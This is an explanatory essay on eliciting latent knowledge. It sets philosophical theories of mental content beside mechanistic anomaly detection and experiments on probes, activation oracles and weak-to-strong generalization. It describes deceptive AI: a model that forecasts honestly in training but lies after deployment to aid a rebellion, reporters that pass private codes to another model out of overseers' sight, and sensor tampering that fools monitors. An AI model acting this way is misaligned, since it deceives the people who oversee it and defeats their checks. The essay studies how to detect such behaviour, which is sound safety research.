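*Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte 2018) keeps Neander's framework but replaces the asymmetry with perceptual constancy and two further conditions. The content must be the most natural cause, the one least like a list of alternatives. If several causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate of them. This account therefore selects redness over potassium, and the diamond over the door.

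The same condition selects the labeller's belief over the diamond. Constancy excludes any particular footage, because many different images lead to the same "yes", and naturalness excludes the list of all such images. But the labeller's belief is a single state that occurs in every one of these cases, and it is a more immediate cause of the answer than the diamond is. Schulte's theory avoids this difficulty because it concerns perception, and a person's belief about an object normally comes after the perceptual state. The difficulty arises for human answers because they come after the belief.

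Even a perfect account of which causal chains are normal in perception might not help the owners. On Neander's view, a frog's visual system can't represent flies as food because it isn't sensitive to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for that sensitivity. Similarly, a labeller's eyes aren't sensitive to the difference between a diamond and a very good fake. Her visual system would then represent "a sparkling object of a certain shape", which also describes the fake.

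### What training selects for

A reporter also has a history of selection, because training keeps the adjustments that lower its loss. Some teleological theorists think learning confers functions, so we can ask what function training gives the reporter.

Evolution sometimes leaves the answer open. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat is downwards, into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above them leads them up to their death. Dretske hoped this was a natural case of getting something wrong, but, as *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts, he conceded that it depends on how the magnets' function is described. They have misfired if their function is to indicate mud without oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. In the bacteria's usual surroundings the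 two always go together, as W and B do in clean training data.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Millikan and Neander's reply to this kind of worry. Suppose rabbits evolve neurons that fire at the sight of dogs and make the rabbits freeze. The neurons also fire at things that merely look like dogs, so one might say selection favoured sensitivity to look-alikes. Millikan and Neander answer that look-alikes don't eat rabbits, so the rabbits' survival depended on avoiding dogs.

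This reply picks out something in the world for the rabbit, but it picks out the label for the reporter. An answer lowers the loss if it matches what the labeller said, whether or not the diamond is there, so agreement with the labeller explains the reporter's success just as avoiding dogs explains the rabbit's.

In Dretske's account of learned functions, a thought gets its meaning during a training period, when a teacher makes sure that the learner responds only to the right things. Fodor objected that a fox shown to the learner just before the end of training would also have produced the thought "dog", so the learner could equally have learned "dog or fox". Similarly, if the trainers had shown the reporter an undetectable screen on the last day of training, they would have labelled the scene "yes". It makes no difference that they meant the diamond, because their intentions affect the reporter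 only through such labels.

### The expected causal history

All these accounts try to say which variable a phrase refers to, but Christiano and colleagues suggest that people may need less than that. When a forecast shows people living ordinary lives, viewers imagine a simple causal history in which the AI kept the people safe and the cameras recorded them as usual. On this view, what matters is telling this history apart from others that would produce the same footage. For example, the data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be filming a moving picture. The figures on screen might be automata or actors, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

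In each of these alternatives, the footage could have looked like almost anything, and it looks normal only because someone deliberately made it look that way. If kidnappers replace a man with a doppelganger, the person on camera looks like the man did yesterday because the kidnappers chose someone who resembles him. The reporter only has to avoid the explanation that people don't change much in a day. It doesn't have to describe the kidnapping, which may involve technology that no human understands, and Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance" as an answer.

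The same test applies to the replaced chair. Replacing it piece by piece makes it less clear whether it is still the same chair, but it is still wrong to explain its appearance by saying that nothing has happened to it. The paper also gives the example of a strawberry that an AI makes from scratch. Nobody may be able to say whether that arrangement of atoms counts as a strawberry, but we can still ask why it looks like one, and growing on a plant either is part of its history or isn't. If the plant is suspect too, we can ask about the seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

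A causal history counts as abnormal only if it conflicts with an explanation that people already have. If Bob is asked for a random number and says "7", his listeners expect no reason beyond chance. Christiano and colleagues don't require the reporter to mention a machine in his brain that nudged him towards 7. But if Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, his listeners assume that he learned this and is recalling it. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and the machine computes the answer itself, then saying that he answered from memory is plainly wrong.

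Their 2021 report also discusses how trainers could use the reason for a reporter's consistent answers as evidence that it is honest. One suggestion is to compare how probable the reason would be if the reporter correctly matched the human's concepts to the predictor's with how probable it would be if the reporter were picked at random. If a correct match has prior odds of one to a million, and the reason is a billion times more probable under a correct match, the odds become a thousand to one in its favour. If the trainers then find that the reporter searches for stories that people would consider consistent, its consistency is no longer surprising under either hypothesis, so the ratio of the two probabilities drops to about one and the odds return to one to a million.

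### Asking whether the reason is the same

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an essay from November 2022, Paul Christiano dropped the reporter and kept the reasons. The proposal has three steps:

1. Trainers collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it does stay there.
2. They find an explanation of how the predictor's weights, applied to these cases, produce forecasts of a safe-looking diamond.
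3. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in a new case, they test whether the same explanation accounts for it.

The method is based on how the predictor arrived at its forecast, so nobody has to find the variable for the diamond or the one for the labeller's belief. The two variables can agree in every trusted case without causing a problem, because the method doesn't require choosing between them.

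Like the biological theories, this one takes its standard of normality from the past, but it does not need the history of training. One could say the predictor forecasts stable diamonds because training rewarded accurate forecasts. Christiano calls this the teleological explanation, and he wants a mechanistic one, in terms of the weights and inputs alone. Such an explanation should exist because training affects the network's behaviour only through the weights.

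Such an explanation has to account for many regularities in the forecasts. An image of a diamond is a pattern of millions of pixels, the views from several cameras fit together, and the diamond looks the same from one minute to the next. A predictor that simulates physics might produce all this because light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The footage is the same, but the arrangement of atoms changed, and the frames match because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light the same way. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test, because atoms normally stay put when small disturbances can't dislodge them, and here a huge disturbance happened to restore the same arrangement. Christiano suggests that if a robber somehow left the diamond on camera for the normal reason,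 we could define that as not stealing it.

Let f(x) be a number that the model computes from an input x, such as the probability that the diamond will look safe. Over the trusted cases, f(x) varies around its average E[f] for reasons that the explanation covers. For a new input x\*, we check how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] those reasons account for. This general method is called mechanistic anomaly detection. It differs from looking for unusual inputs, since a model can process an ordinary input in an unusual way, or an unusual input in the ordinary way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) stresses that the method doesn't require guessing in advance what will trigger the bad behaviour, though the paper's tests suggest that current detectors suit only low-stakes uses.

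### A threshold for good reasons

A predictor may forecast a safe diamond for many reasons. Tampering may be one of them even if no trusted case involves it, because the predictor always gives tampering some probability. The Alignment Research Center therefore sets a threshold ε, larger than the share of forecasts that could be due to tampering. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted forecasts might be the complete set of good reasons. A new case passes only if every such set accounts for its forecast. The table shows an imaginary vault with ε at 0.1%.

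| Reason the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted forecasts | Can a set omit it? | Result in a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | No | Passes |
| The door stops the robber | 9.91% | No | Passes |
| A trapdoor catches the robber | 0.04% | Yes | Flagged |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.05% | Yes | Flagged |

The method flags the trapdoor, even though it protects the diamond, because the trapdoor is as rare as tampering. The problem gets worse if the predictor works by a vast number of small rules. If it had a billion equally common ways of predicting that objects stay where they are, and ε were one in a billion, the test would flag all of them. Christiano considers this manageable, since trainers can lower ε by removing doubtful cases, or ask the vault for a range of plans whose reasons occur in roughly the normal proportions.

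The method also requires that choosing a set of reasons be like choosing terms from a sum. If a set could be any classifier that marks individual cases as good or bad, it could accept all the trusted cases and reject only the new one, so the test would flag every new case.

### Good plans that are also unusual

A more serious false alarm occurs when the vault invents a defence. If nobody tried to rob it in the trusted cases, stopping a robber is as new a reason for the diamond to look safe as tampering is. In the comments under paulfchristiano (2022), *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, on the AI Alignment Forum, Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, people want things done for unusual reasons. Christiano had already replied to part of this in the essay, writing that an AI restricted to normal reasons might still find plans that no human could understand, and that in some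 uses it would be enough to flag an unfamiliar case for people to examine.

He also sketched a way to accept the new defence. He saw no solution with a single sensor, because nothing then separates "the diamond is safe" from other events on the way to the sensor. But if there is a camera, and a pressure plate under the diamond, the diamond's safety makes both instruments look right, whether nobody comes or a clever defence stops the robber. A robber who wants to fake the readings has to tamper with each instrument.

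The revised test requires an explanation that accounts for nearly all of the instruments' agreement in the trusted cases and for each instrument's reading in the new case. Among such explanations, it uses the one that accounts for the least agreement in the new case. If a robber has tampered, that explanation can include tampering's effect on the camera and its effect on the plate, but leave out the fact that these effects made the two agree. The agreement is unexplained, so the test flags the case. If a clever defence stopped the robber, the explanation has to include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, since neither reading can be explained without it. It already includes the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement, because the trusted cases require that. The agreement is therefore explained, and the case passes.

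This resembles the search for a common cause of many witnesses, but it uses the predictor's internal workings instead of only the correlations between records. It can fail in a similar way if the thief leaves a fake of the right weight on the plate. If the explanation of the trusted cases runs through "an object with the right look and weight is on the pedestal", the fake affects both instruments in the same way, and the looser test would pass it. The original test would flag it because the object arrived abnormally. In 2022 the Center had mostly put the two-sensor idea aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like.

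### What counts as an explanation

The scheme needs a notion of explanation that Christiano said did not yet exist in adequate form. Requiring a proof is too strict, since nobody expects to prove from a large network's weights that the diamonds in its model of the world stay where they are. Running the network on every trusted case doesn't explain enough, because "the weights produce this forecast" is equally true in cases of tampering.

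The Center's own candidate lies in between. Mark Xu, who worked on it, discussed the paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* in an interview with Filan (2023). The researchers hope the paper will lead to a mathematical definition of an anomaly. The idea is to treat quantities as unrelated until there is an argument that they are related, and revise the estimate with each new argument. Suppose the two linked neurons that represent the diamond at minutes 10 and 11 each show it in the room in 90% of scenes. If they were unrelated, they would differ in 18% of scenes, and the large weight between them explains why they almost never differ. Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is another candidate.

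In 2021, Christiano and colleagues considered several other views of what a reason might be. It could be a chain of local relationships that together explain a larger one, a fact about which parts of a model are independent of each other given the rest, or a relationship that holds for all inputs and not just typical ones. They thought few relevant relationships would hold for all inputs.

### One mechanism or two

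Even with a definition of explanation, someone has to decide when two explanations are the same. Applying the threshold ε requires the reasons to be already separated, as they are in the table of the imaginary vault.

Christiano's essay gives an example in the Game of Life, with one sensor at cell (25, 25) and another at (75, 75). In every trusted case, the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, because a single glider has travelled diagonally from one to the other. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. "One glider passed both sensors" explains only the trusted cases, but "a glider arrived at each sensor at the right moment" explains the new case as well. If the explanation instead describes every cell along the glider's path, a speck of debris that changes nothing important would count as a new mechanism. People can see which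 description is right here because they know what they want to detect, but a general method has to find it without that knowledge.

The difficulty matters most for an AI that hides its aims. Christiano imagines a model that cares only about producing paperclips. In training it makes accurate forecasts because it must to survive, and after deployment it gives false ones to help a robot rebellion. He hopes the method would detect a change. In training, the forecasts vary because the model's beliefs vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. After deployment, they vary with its strategy. But "the model says whatever will lead to the most paperclips" is true of both periods, and under that explanation nothing about the rebellion would be abnormal. The method has to use the finer description here, but not one so fine that every clever defence counts as a theft.

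Finding the explanations is a separate difficulty, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that it would be impossible under any plan. The approaches he considered plausible learn the features that a network uses and work backwards through it. He suspected that where these approaches fail, training could not produce a direct translator even from perfect labels for every case, so the failure would not be specific to this method.

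## Choosing the variable that explains successful action

The causal-explanatory rule selects the variable that explains why people say the diamond is in the room. It could instead select the one that explains why acting on what they say works. A buyer who believes the diamond is there will pay for it whether or not she is right. Her belief explains that attempt, but she gets the diamond only if it is there, so the fact explains her success.

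| Diamond in the room (W)? | Buyer believes it is (B)? | What she says | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "It's there" | Pays | Gets the diamond |
| No | Yes | "It's there" | Pays | Loses her money |
| Yes | No | "It's gone" | Refuses to pay | Misses a diamond she could have had |
| No | No | "It's gone" | Refuses to pay | Keeps her money |

What she says depends only on her belief. The result of a purchase also depends on the fact, so the rule has to hold her action fixed and compare only the cases in which she pays. Her belief is the same in all of them, so it can't explain why some purchases work and others fail. In the worked example, 5% of her purchases fail, which leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about each one. Knowing the fact removes all of that uncertainty, while knowing her belief doesn't reduce it.

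### Beliefs that guarantee success

The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1927 about a chicken that avoids certain caterpillars. Avoiding them is useful exactly when they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that we might call this behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte turned this remark into a general theory in 1990 (Nanay 2012, *Success semantics*). For Whyte, a belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that the actions it causes together with a desire will fulfil that desire. The buyer's belief and her wish for the diamond together make her pay, and paying brings her the diamond if it is in the room.

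The diamond's presence in the room doesn't guarantee that the buyer will succeed, because a courier might lose it on the way. Her success is guaranteed only if the diamond is in the parcel she opens. The parcel comes between the room and her success, so it screens off the room from her success, just as the belief screened off the fact from the answer. If buying were the only action we considered, "the diamond is in the room" would mean that it will be in the parcel.

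The standard reply is to compare many actions based on the same belief. Someone who believes there are cookies in the cupboard may combine that belief with different beliefs each time they act on it. We can treat these cases as simultaneous equations and solve for the condition that the cookie belief contributes to all of them. Similarly, the vault's owner might sell the diamond, exhibit it or have it set in a ring. The sale depends on the courier, the exhibition on the lights and the ring on the jeweller's skill, but all three also depend on the diamond.

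Simon Blackburn and Robert Brandom objected that an action can fail because of an obstacle the person has no belief about, such as a locked cupboard door. Whyte answered that people also act on a belief that nothing will get in their way. Nanay argues that this doesn't help. If this belief is one people need before they will act, its truth doesn't guarantee success, since people often try things they think have only a chance of working. If it is defined as whatever further belief must be true to guarantee success, the theory is true by definition and explains nothing.

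Nanay restricts the theory to the simple mental states that directly guide action. A later thesis, also called *Success Semantics*, applies it to whole sets of beliefs but requires only that accurate beliefs make success more likely, not that they guarantee it. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado (2018) argues that unforeseen obstacles defeat the revised versions too, including Nanay's. These obstacles matter less for the SmartVault, because a reporter that took "the diamond is in the room" to mean "it is there and the courier won't lose it" would raise too many alarms but wouldn't call an empty room safe.

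### The correlation that does the work

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, sets beliefs and desires aside and asks what simpler internal states, such as a neuron's firing rate, represent. Any such state correlates with many things. On Shea's account, the state represents the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system achieves its results. A result counts if the system can reach it from a range of starting points and if evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised the behaviour that produces it.

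His toy example is a device that moves along a line and stops at a power source. One of its components correlates with both the device's position and the activity of the sensors that feed that component. The correlation with position directly helps explain how the device reaches the power source, while the correlation with sensor activity does so only if we add that sensor activity correlates with position. The component therefore represents position, even though the sensors are closer to it in the causal chain.

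Shea also gives a rough test, on which the best candidate is the correlation that increases success most when strengthened and reduces it most when weakened. Suppose the buyer relies on the labeller's answers, which match the labeller's belief 99% of the time and the fact 94.1% of the time. The test then selects the fact. If the answers always matched the belief, the buyer would make the right decision 95% of the time, whereas if they always matched the fact, she would always be right. If the match with the belief fell by nine percentage points, she would be right 86% of the time, compared with 85.1% if the match with the fact fell by the same amount.

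The philosopher Frances Egan thinks Shea's account depends on the interests of whoever is explaining. Shea replied that every science relies on causal explanation, so representation is no more relative to our interests than any other scientific property. He does accept some indeterminacy. For the toy device, power sources are the only places worth reaching, so nothing determines whether the component that tracks the target represents "power source" or "place worth reaching". A dealer who only resells diamonds is in a similar position if some fakes are good enough to satisfy every later owner, because his sales would then depend on having something that passes for a diamond.

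### Who records the success

To apply the rule, we need a record of which actions succeeded. Whyte faced a version of this problem in explaining what makes a desire be for one thing rather than another. He first proposed that a basic desire is for whatever makes it go away and makes the person more likely to repeat what she did. But a woman who wants real cherries and can't tell them from imitations may be satisfied with imitations and go back to the same seller. Whyte therefore asked what would still satisfy her however much her senses improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't say what counts as an improvement without already assuming what the woman wants.

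The diamond buyer's records have the same weakness. Suppose that 500 of her 10,000 purchases are fakes and she discovers 400 of them on delivery. She records 9,600 successes, and the hypothesis that she succeeds when she gets "a diamond, or a fake that passes her inspection" fits every record. Whether the stone is a diamond leaves about 0.036 bits per purchase unexplained. If the hypothesis that includes fakes takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the better explanation after about 28,000 purchases, compared with 4,100 labels in the worked example. Her records are better evidence than the labels because she can handle what she bought, but they still depend on what she believes about it.

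Some results, such as whether a glazier's diamond cuts glass, don't depend on anyone's opinion. But trainers would still need a person or an instrument to record the cut, and a thief could try to fool either.

When the learner is a neural network, the training signal records which actions succeeded. Shea discusses ALCOVE, a network that sorts objects into two boxes. Training replaces the connections that lead to wrong sorting, which gives the network the function of sorting correctly. If the trainer always counted a certain fake as a diamond, the network's function would include putting that fake in the diamond box. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies Shea's approach to language models, and counts an outcome as successful if outcomes of that kind helped to reinforce the behaviour in the past.

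*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo, 2023) argues that some language models, particularly those trained on human feedback, have the causal and historical relations to the world that meaning requires. In this training, people rate a model's answers, and the model learns to give answers they rate highly. That may be enough for the model's words to be about the world, but it doesn't settle whether they are about the facts or about what the rater believes, because a rater rewards the answers she believes.

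### Answers that help a person forecast

Trainers could replace the rating with a test in which a person uses the reporter's answers to predict the rest of the video. The reporter would get a higher reward when the predictions were accurate, so whether an answer had helped would depend on what the video showed.

The Alignment Research Center replied that the human simulator's answers would help more than the direct translator's. Suppose a thief corrupts the camera's memory in a way that no human understands, so that the footage keeps showing a diamond after he takes it. A person who trusts the translator's report that the diamond is gone expects to see an empty pedestal, while a person who trusts the simulator's report that it is safe correctly predicts footage of a diamond. The simulator first works out the later footage and then gives the answer that fits it in the human's model of the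 world, so a person who reasons with that model will predict well.

The simulator needs extra computation to forecast all that footage, and trainers could penalise this. But the Center points out that this brings back the problem of the robber who tampers first. In that case, the reporter can detect that the tampering has worked before it can detect whether he takes the diamond.

### Answers that help another AI

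If another AI reads the answers, no person's beliefs affect the record of success. In some contest entries, a second model guesses the predictor's internal state. A few others rewarded the reporter for helping the second model forecast observations or carry out a physical task, such as tampering with sensors or defending them. In all of these entries, the reporter and the second model can still succeed by using a private code.

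The Center notes that a code can carry more information than honest answers unless the true answers are as unpredictable as possible. Suppose there are 100 unrelated questions about possible tampering, and the true answer to each is "yes" 1% of the time. Honest answers carry about 8 bits in total, while a reporter that chose its answers freely could transmit 100 bits. If trainers forced it to answer "yes" only as often as people expect, such as 5% of the time, it could still transmit up to about 29 bits, provided the two models could work out such a code.

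Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize for a version that builds the second AI into the predictor. Their predictor has to forecast the second half of a video using only the reporter's answers to questions it asks in ordinary language. The reporter also trains on human labels, which is meant to keep its language natural. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen in the first half, and the screen may rip in the second. A simulator that answers as a person would after watching the first half never mentions the screen, so the predictor can't foresee the rip. The translator mentions the screen, which improves the forecast.

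This incentive depends on training cases in which people miss something that later shows up on camera. If the tampering never becomes visible, knowing where the diamond is doesn't improve the forecast. The proposers also saw that the reporter might hide information in its answers, or the predictor might ask "What was the input?" and do its own reasoning. They suggested penalising long or unpredictable answers, and questions and answers that don't look human. They accept that simple penalties won't stop hidden codes in general, and that limiting answer length could make the predictor less accurate.

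*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a working method related to these proposals. One model reads an activation, the list of numbers that makes up a language model's internal state at one point in a text, and describes it in English. A second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The training score is the similarity between the rebuilt activation and the original (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*). Anthropic reports that the descriptions became more informative as the score improved.

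A private code could also score well, so something else has to keep the words close to their ordinary meanings. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a preliminary stage in which both models learn from activations paired with summaries, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote from the text before each activation. So the models first learn what a reader could say about the text, which corresponds to the evidence E, and only the later training rewards them for anything more.

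A common objection is that the first model may only be restating the text, much as the predictor might select its own input. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on altered copies of language models, which had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The describing model had not trained on these copies, yet it gave three different answers when three copies of the same model read identical text, so it was not just restating the text. Because the test concerns a word that training had put into the model, it doesn't show whether a description would be right about a diamond.

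### Reasoning with the human's model

The Center also discussed a predictor that delegates part of its work to a second AI, which reasons within the human's model of the world. The predictor runs for a while, and the reporter translates its state into human terms. The second AI works out what should follow, and the reporter translates the result back so the predictor can finish the forecast. A direct translator might often save computation, but a human simulator would save none, because the predictor would already have done all the human's reasoning to produce the translation.

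But a dishonest reporter could save even more. It could describe an imaginary room where a computer is running a calculation the predictor needs, and add that the output will decide what happens next. The second AI would then spend most of its effort on that calculation. If the predictor could choose any calculation, the Center says, this would be close to the best possible use of the second AI. The saving would depend on the calculation's result, not on the diamond's location.

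## What experiments on language models have found

Researchers have no SmartVault predictor to study, so they use language models instead. A language model learns to predict text, as the SmartVault predictor learns to predict footage, and that text often includes people with mistaken beliefs. Experiments can therefore test whether the model represents a fact separately from what someone believes about it, and which of the two a reporter learns from labels.

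### A fact and a character's belief about it

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how models track the beliefs of two characters in a short story. Bob and Carla each fill an opaque container with a different drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. If neither can see the other fill a container, the right answer about the other's container is "unknown". The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, and 80 stories for which it answers correctly.

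To find where the model keeps each piece of information, the researchers ran it on two stories, copied its activations at a chosen layer from one run into the other, and checked how the answer changed. In one test, the answer was "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the other. When they copied the activations at the end of the prompt into the original run, at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the other drink in the original story. At those layers, the activations pointed to a place in the story, such as "the first drink mentioned", and the model retrieved the drink itself only between layers 52 and 56.

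When the story says that one character can watch the other, the model attaches a marker to that sentence and later uses it to look up what the watched character did. In a story where the character can't watch the other, replacing this sentence's activations with those from a story where they can changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

In these stories, the model seems to record each fact once and, when a question requires a character's belief, work it out from the fact and what the character could see. This makes a ban on human variables harder to apply, because trainers may have no belief variable to ban until the question arrives.

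The stories mostly test missing knowledge, since a character who saw nothing has no belief about the drink. The fooled labeller has a false belief, but Prakash and colleagues report the same mechanism on BigToM, a set of stories that includes false beliefs.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories from BigToM to look for both the fact and a character's belief about it in a model's activations. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, with or without Noor seeing. The researchers gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small openly available model, the story and a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They then trained probes on the model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier, here a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. One set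 of probes predicted whether the statement was true, and another whether Noor believed it.

Probes could read the truth from many of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. Noor's belief was much harder to find. Probes on most heads did no better than baseline, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

The researchers also pushed the activations in the direction that the probes associated with "the character believes this, and it is false". The table shows what share of questions about a character's belief each model then answered correctly.

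| Model | Character's belief is true | Character's belief is false | Both versions of the story right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering in random directions had almost no effect, so the identified directions do influence the answers. In DeepSeek, though, steering mainly moved the answers towards false beliefs and hardly improved the model's ability to tell the two versions of a story apart.

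### Models trained to read activations

The closest existing thing to the SmartVault's reporter is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in English as input, and answers the question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples. Some were questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as "Is this statement true?". In the rest, the trained model had to predict the words just before or after the point in a text where the activations came from.

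In one test, the researchers applied the oracles to models that hint at a secret word, like those in the test of natural language autoencoders. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations, even though it had never trained on models altered in this way. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty, answer even when their confidence is low.

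Like a natural language autoencoder, an oracle may only be restating the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer using only that reconstruction. Researchers can rule this out by asking for facts that the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented people, each with a favourite food, sport and so on, and then gave the models only "My name is" and a person's name. The oracles for the openly available models identified the person's attributes about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 identified them 35% of the time.

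None of these tests involves a labeller who is wrong. The researchers treat the labels on the true-or-false questions as correct, so an oracle that learned "what the people who made this dataset would say" would score as well as one that reports what the model represents as true. Predicting nearby words involves no labeller, and so avoids labelling mistakes, but its targets are the evidence E. *Building Better Activation Oracles* still predicts that the largest improvements will come from a better training task of this kind.

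### Training on a mistaken labeller's answers

A test of the screening-off argument needs labels that contain mistakes, a model that represents the truth anyway, and an answer key. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) provides all three. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and follows a faulty rule when it contains "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and he judges whether one sentence implies another by looking for words like "not" and "never".

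Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations using different labels, then scored the probes against the truth. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows averages for Bob's hardest questions.

| What the probe trained on | Score against the truth |
|---|---|
| Bob's prompts, labelled with Bob's answers | 0.53 |
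| Alice's easiest questions, labelled correctly (best method) | 0.79 |
| Bob's prompts, labelled correctly | 0.86 |

The first and last rows use activations from the same layer of the same models. A probe trained with correct labels recovered the truth from these activations almost as well as from Alice's prompts, where the figure was 0.87. With Bob's labels, the probe did little better than chance. The researchers also tested probes trained on Bob's labels on Alice's prompts, where the models answer correctly. The probes' outputs did not match the models' answers there either, so the probes hadn't recovered the truth.

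This agrees with the calculation in bits. Bob's rules predict his answers better than the truth does, so fitting his answers selects those rules instead of the truth. But his mistakes are unusually easy to learn, because each follows a rule that can be stated in one line and that fine-tuning had already taught the model to apply.

Collin Burns and colleagues tested labels with less regular mistakes in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small language model to label examples and trained a larger one on those labels, both from the GPT-4 family. They then measured the gap between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy the larger model would have reached with correct labels, and how much of that gap the larger model closed. A larger model that only copied the small one would close none of it.

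On 22 language tasks, students usually closed more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often closed more than half. On chess puzzles, students closed almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could close more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. On predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually closed about 10%.

The students outperformed the supervisors whose judgements they trained on, which at first seems to contradict the screening-off argument. But they also copied some of the supervisors' mistakes, because they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Suppose a supervisor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and the student agrees with 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The student is then right 88% of the time. If training on correct labels would have made it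 right 95% of the time, it has closed about half the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and that figure. But it agrees with the supervisor 84% of the time, and a student that copied no mistakes could agree at most 80% of the time.

The amount of training also matters, as it did when the belief hypothesis needed about 4,100 labels to overtake the fact hypothesis. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that with unlimited data a student should imitate its supervisor perfectly. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping each student at its most accurate point would have closed another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong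 model's errors and concludes that developers should avoid training it too long on weak labels.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors, at least from limited data. In their first experiments, students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. People's mistakes could be easier to imitate, because a model that has read large amounts of human writing has seen many more examples of them than of a particular small model's mistakes.

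The researchers reduced the copying by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, the median share of the gap closed on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few settings, the student then matched the truth more often than it matched the labels it had trained on. The term strengthens whatever the student already tends to predict, so it helps when that is the truth, but it would not help if the student tended to predict what people believe instead.

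### Training on labels that are always right

When the labels contain no mistakes, several candidates can fit them equally well, and an experiment measures which one training happens to select. In their main experiment, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the labels are correct and the model's output matches them. A probe could fit these labels by reading either the truth or what the model is about to say, so the researchers tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two differ.

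Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth. The best method closed 89% of the gap between probes that match Bob's answers and probes that match the true answers, or 75% when it was trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. That fits the reasoning behind Christiano and colleagues' penalty on late variables, since a model computes what it will output towards the end. As a simple precaution, the researchers used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on the training distribution.

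These probes did not reproduce the model's own output, but the experiments can't show whether they learned the truth or the labeller's opinion. Alice, who supplies the labels, is right about the hard questions too, so a probe that had learned what Alice would say would score the same as one that had learned the truth. An experiment could separate the two only if Alice were right about the easy questions and wrong about some of the hard ones.

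*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the SmartVault. One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a "vault" holds a diamond, and a protector and a robber each take several actions. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and whether a printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber removes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has already rewritten the code that reports shine and the code that prints the description. As a result, all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

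The training data contains 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 others. In 10% of the others, the diamond is gone but every measurement is positive. Only the researchers know which programs these are. The task is to score programs in which the diamond is really there above those in which it only appears to be.

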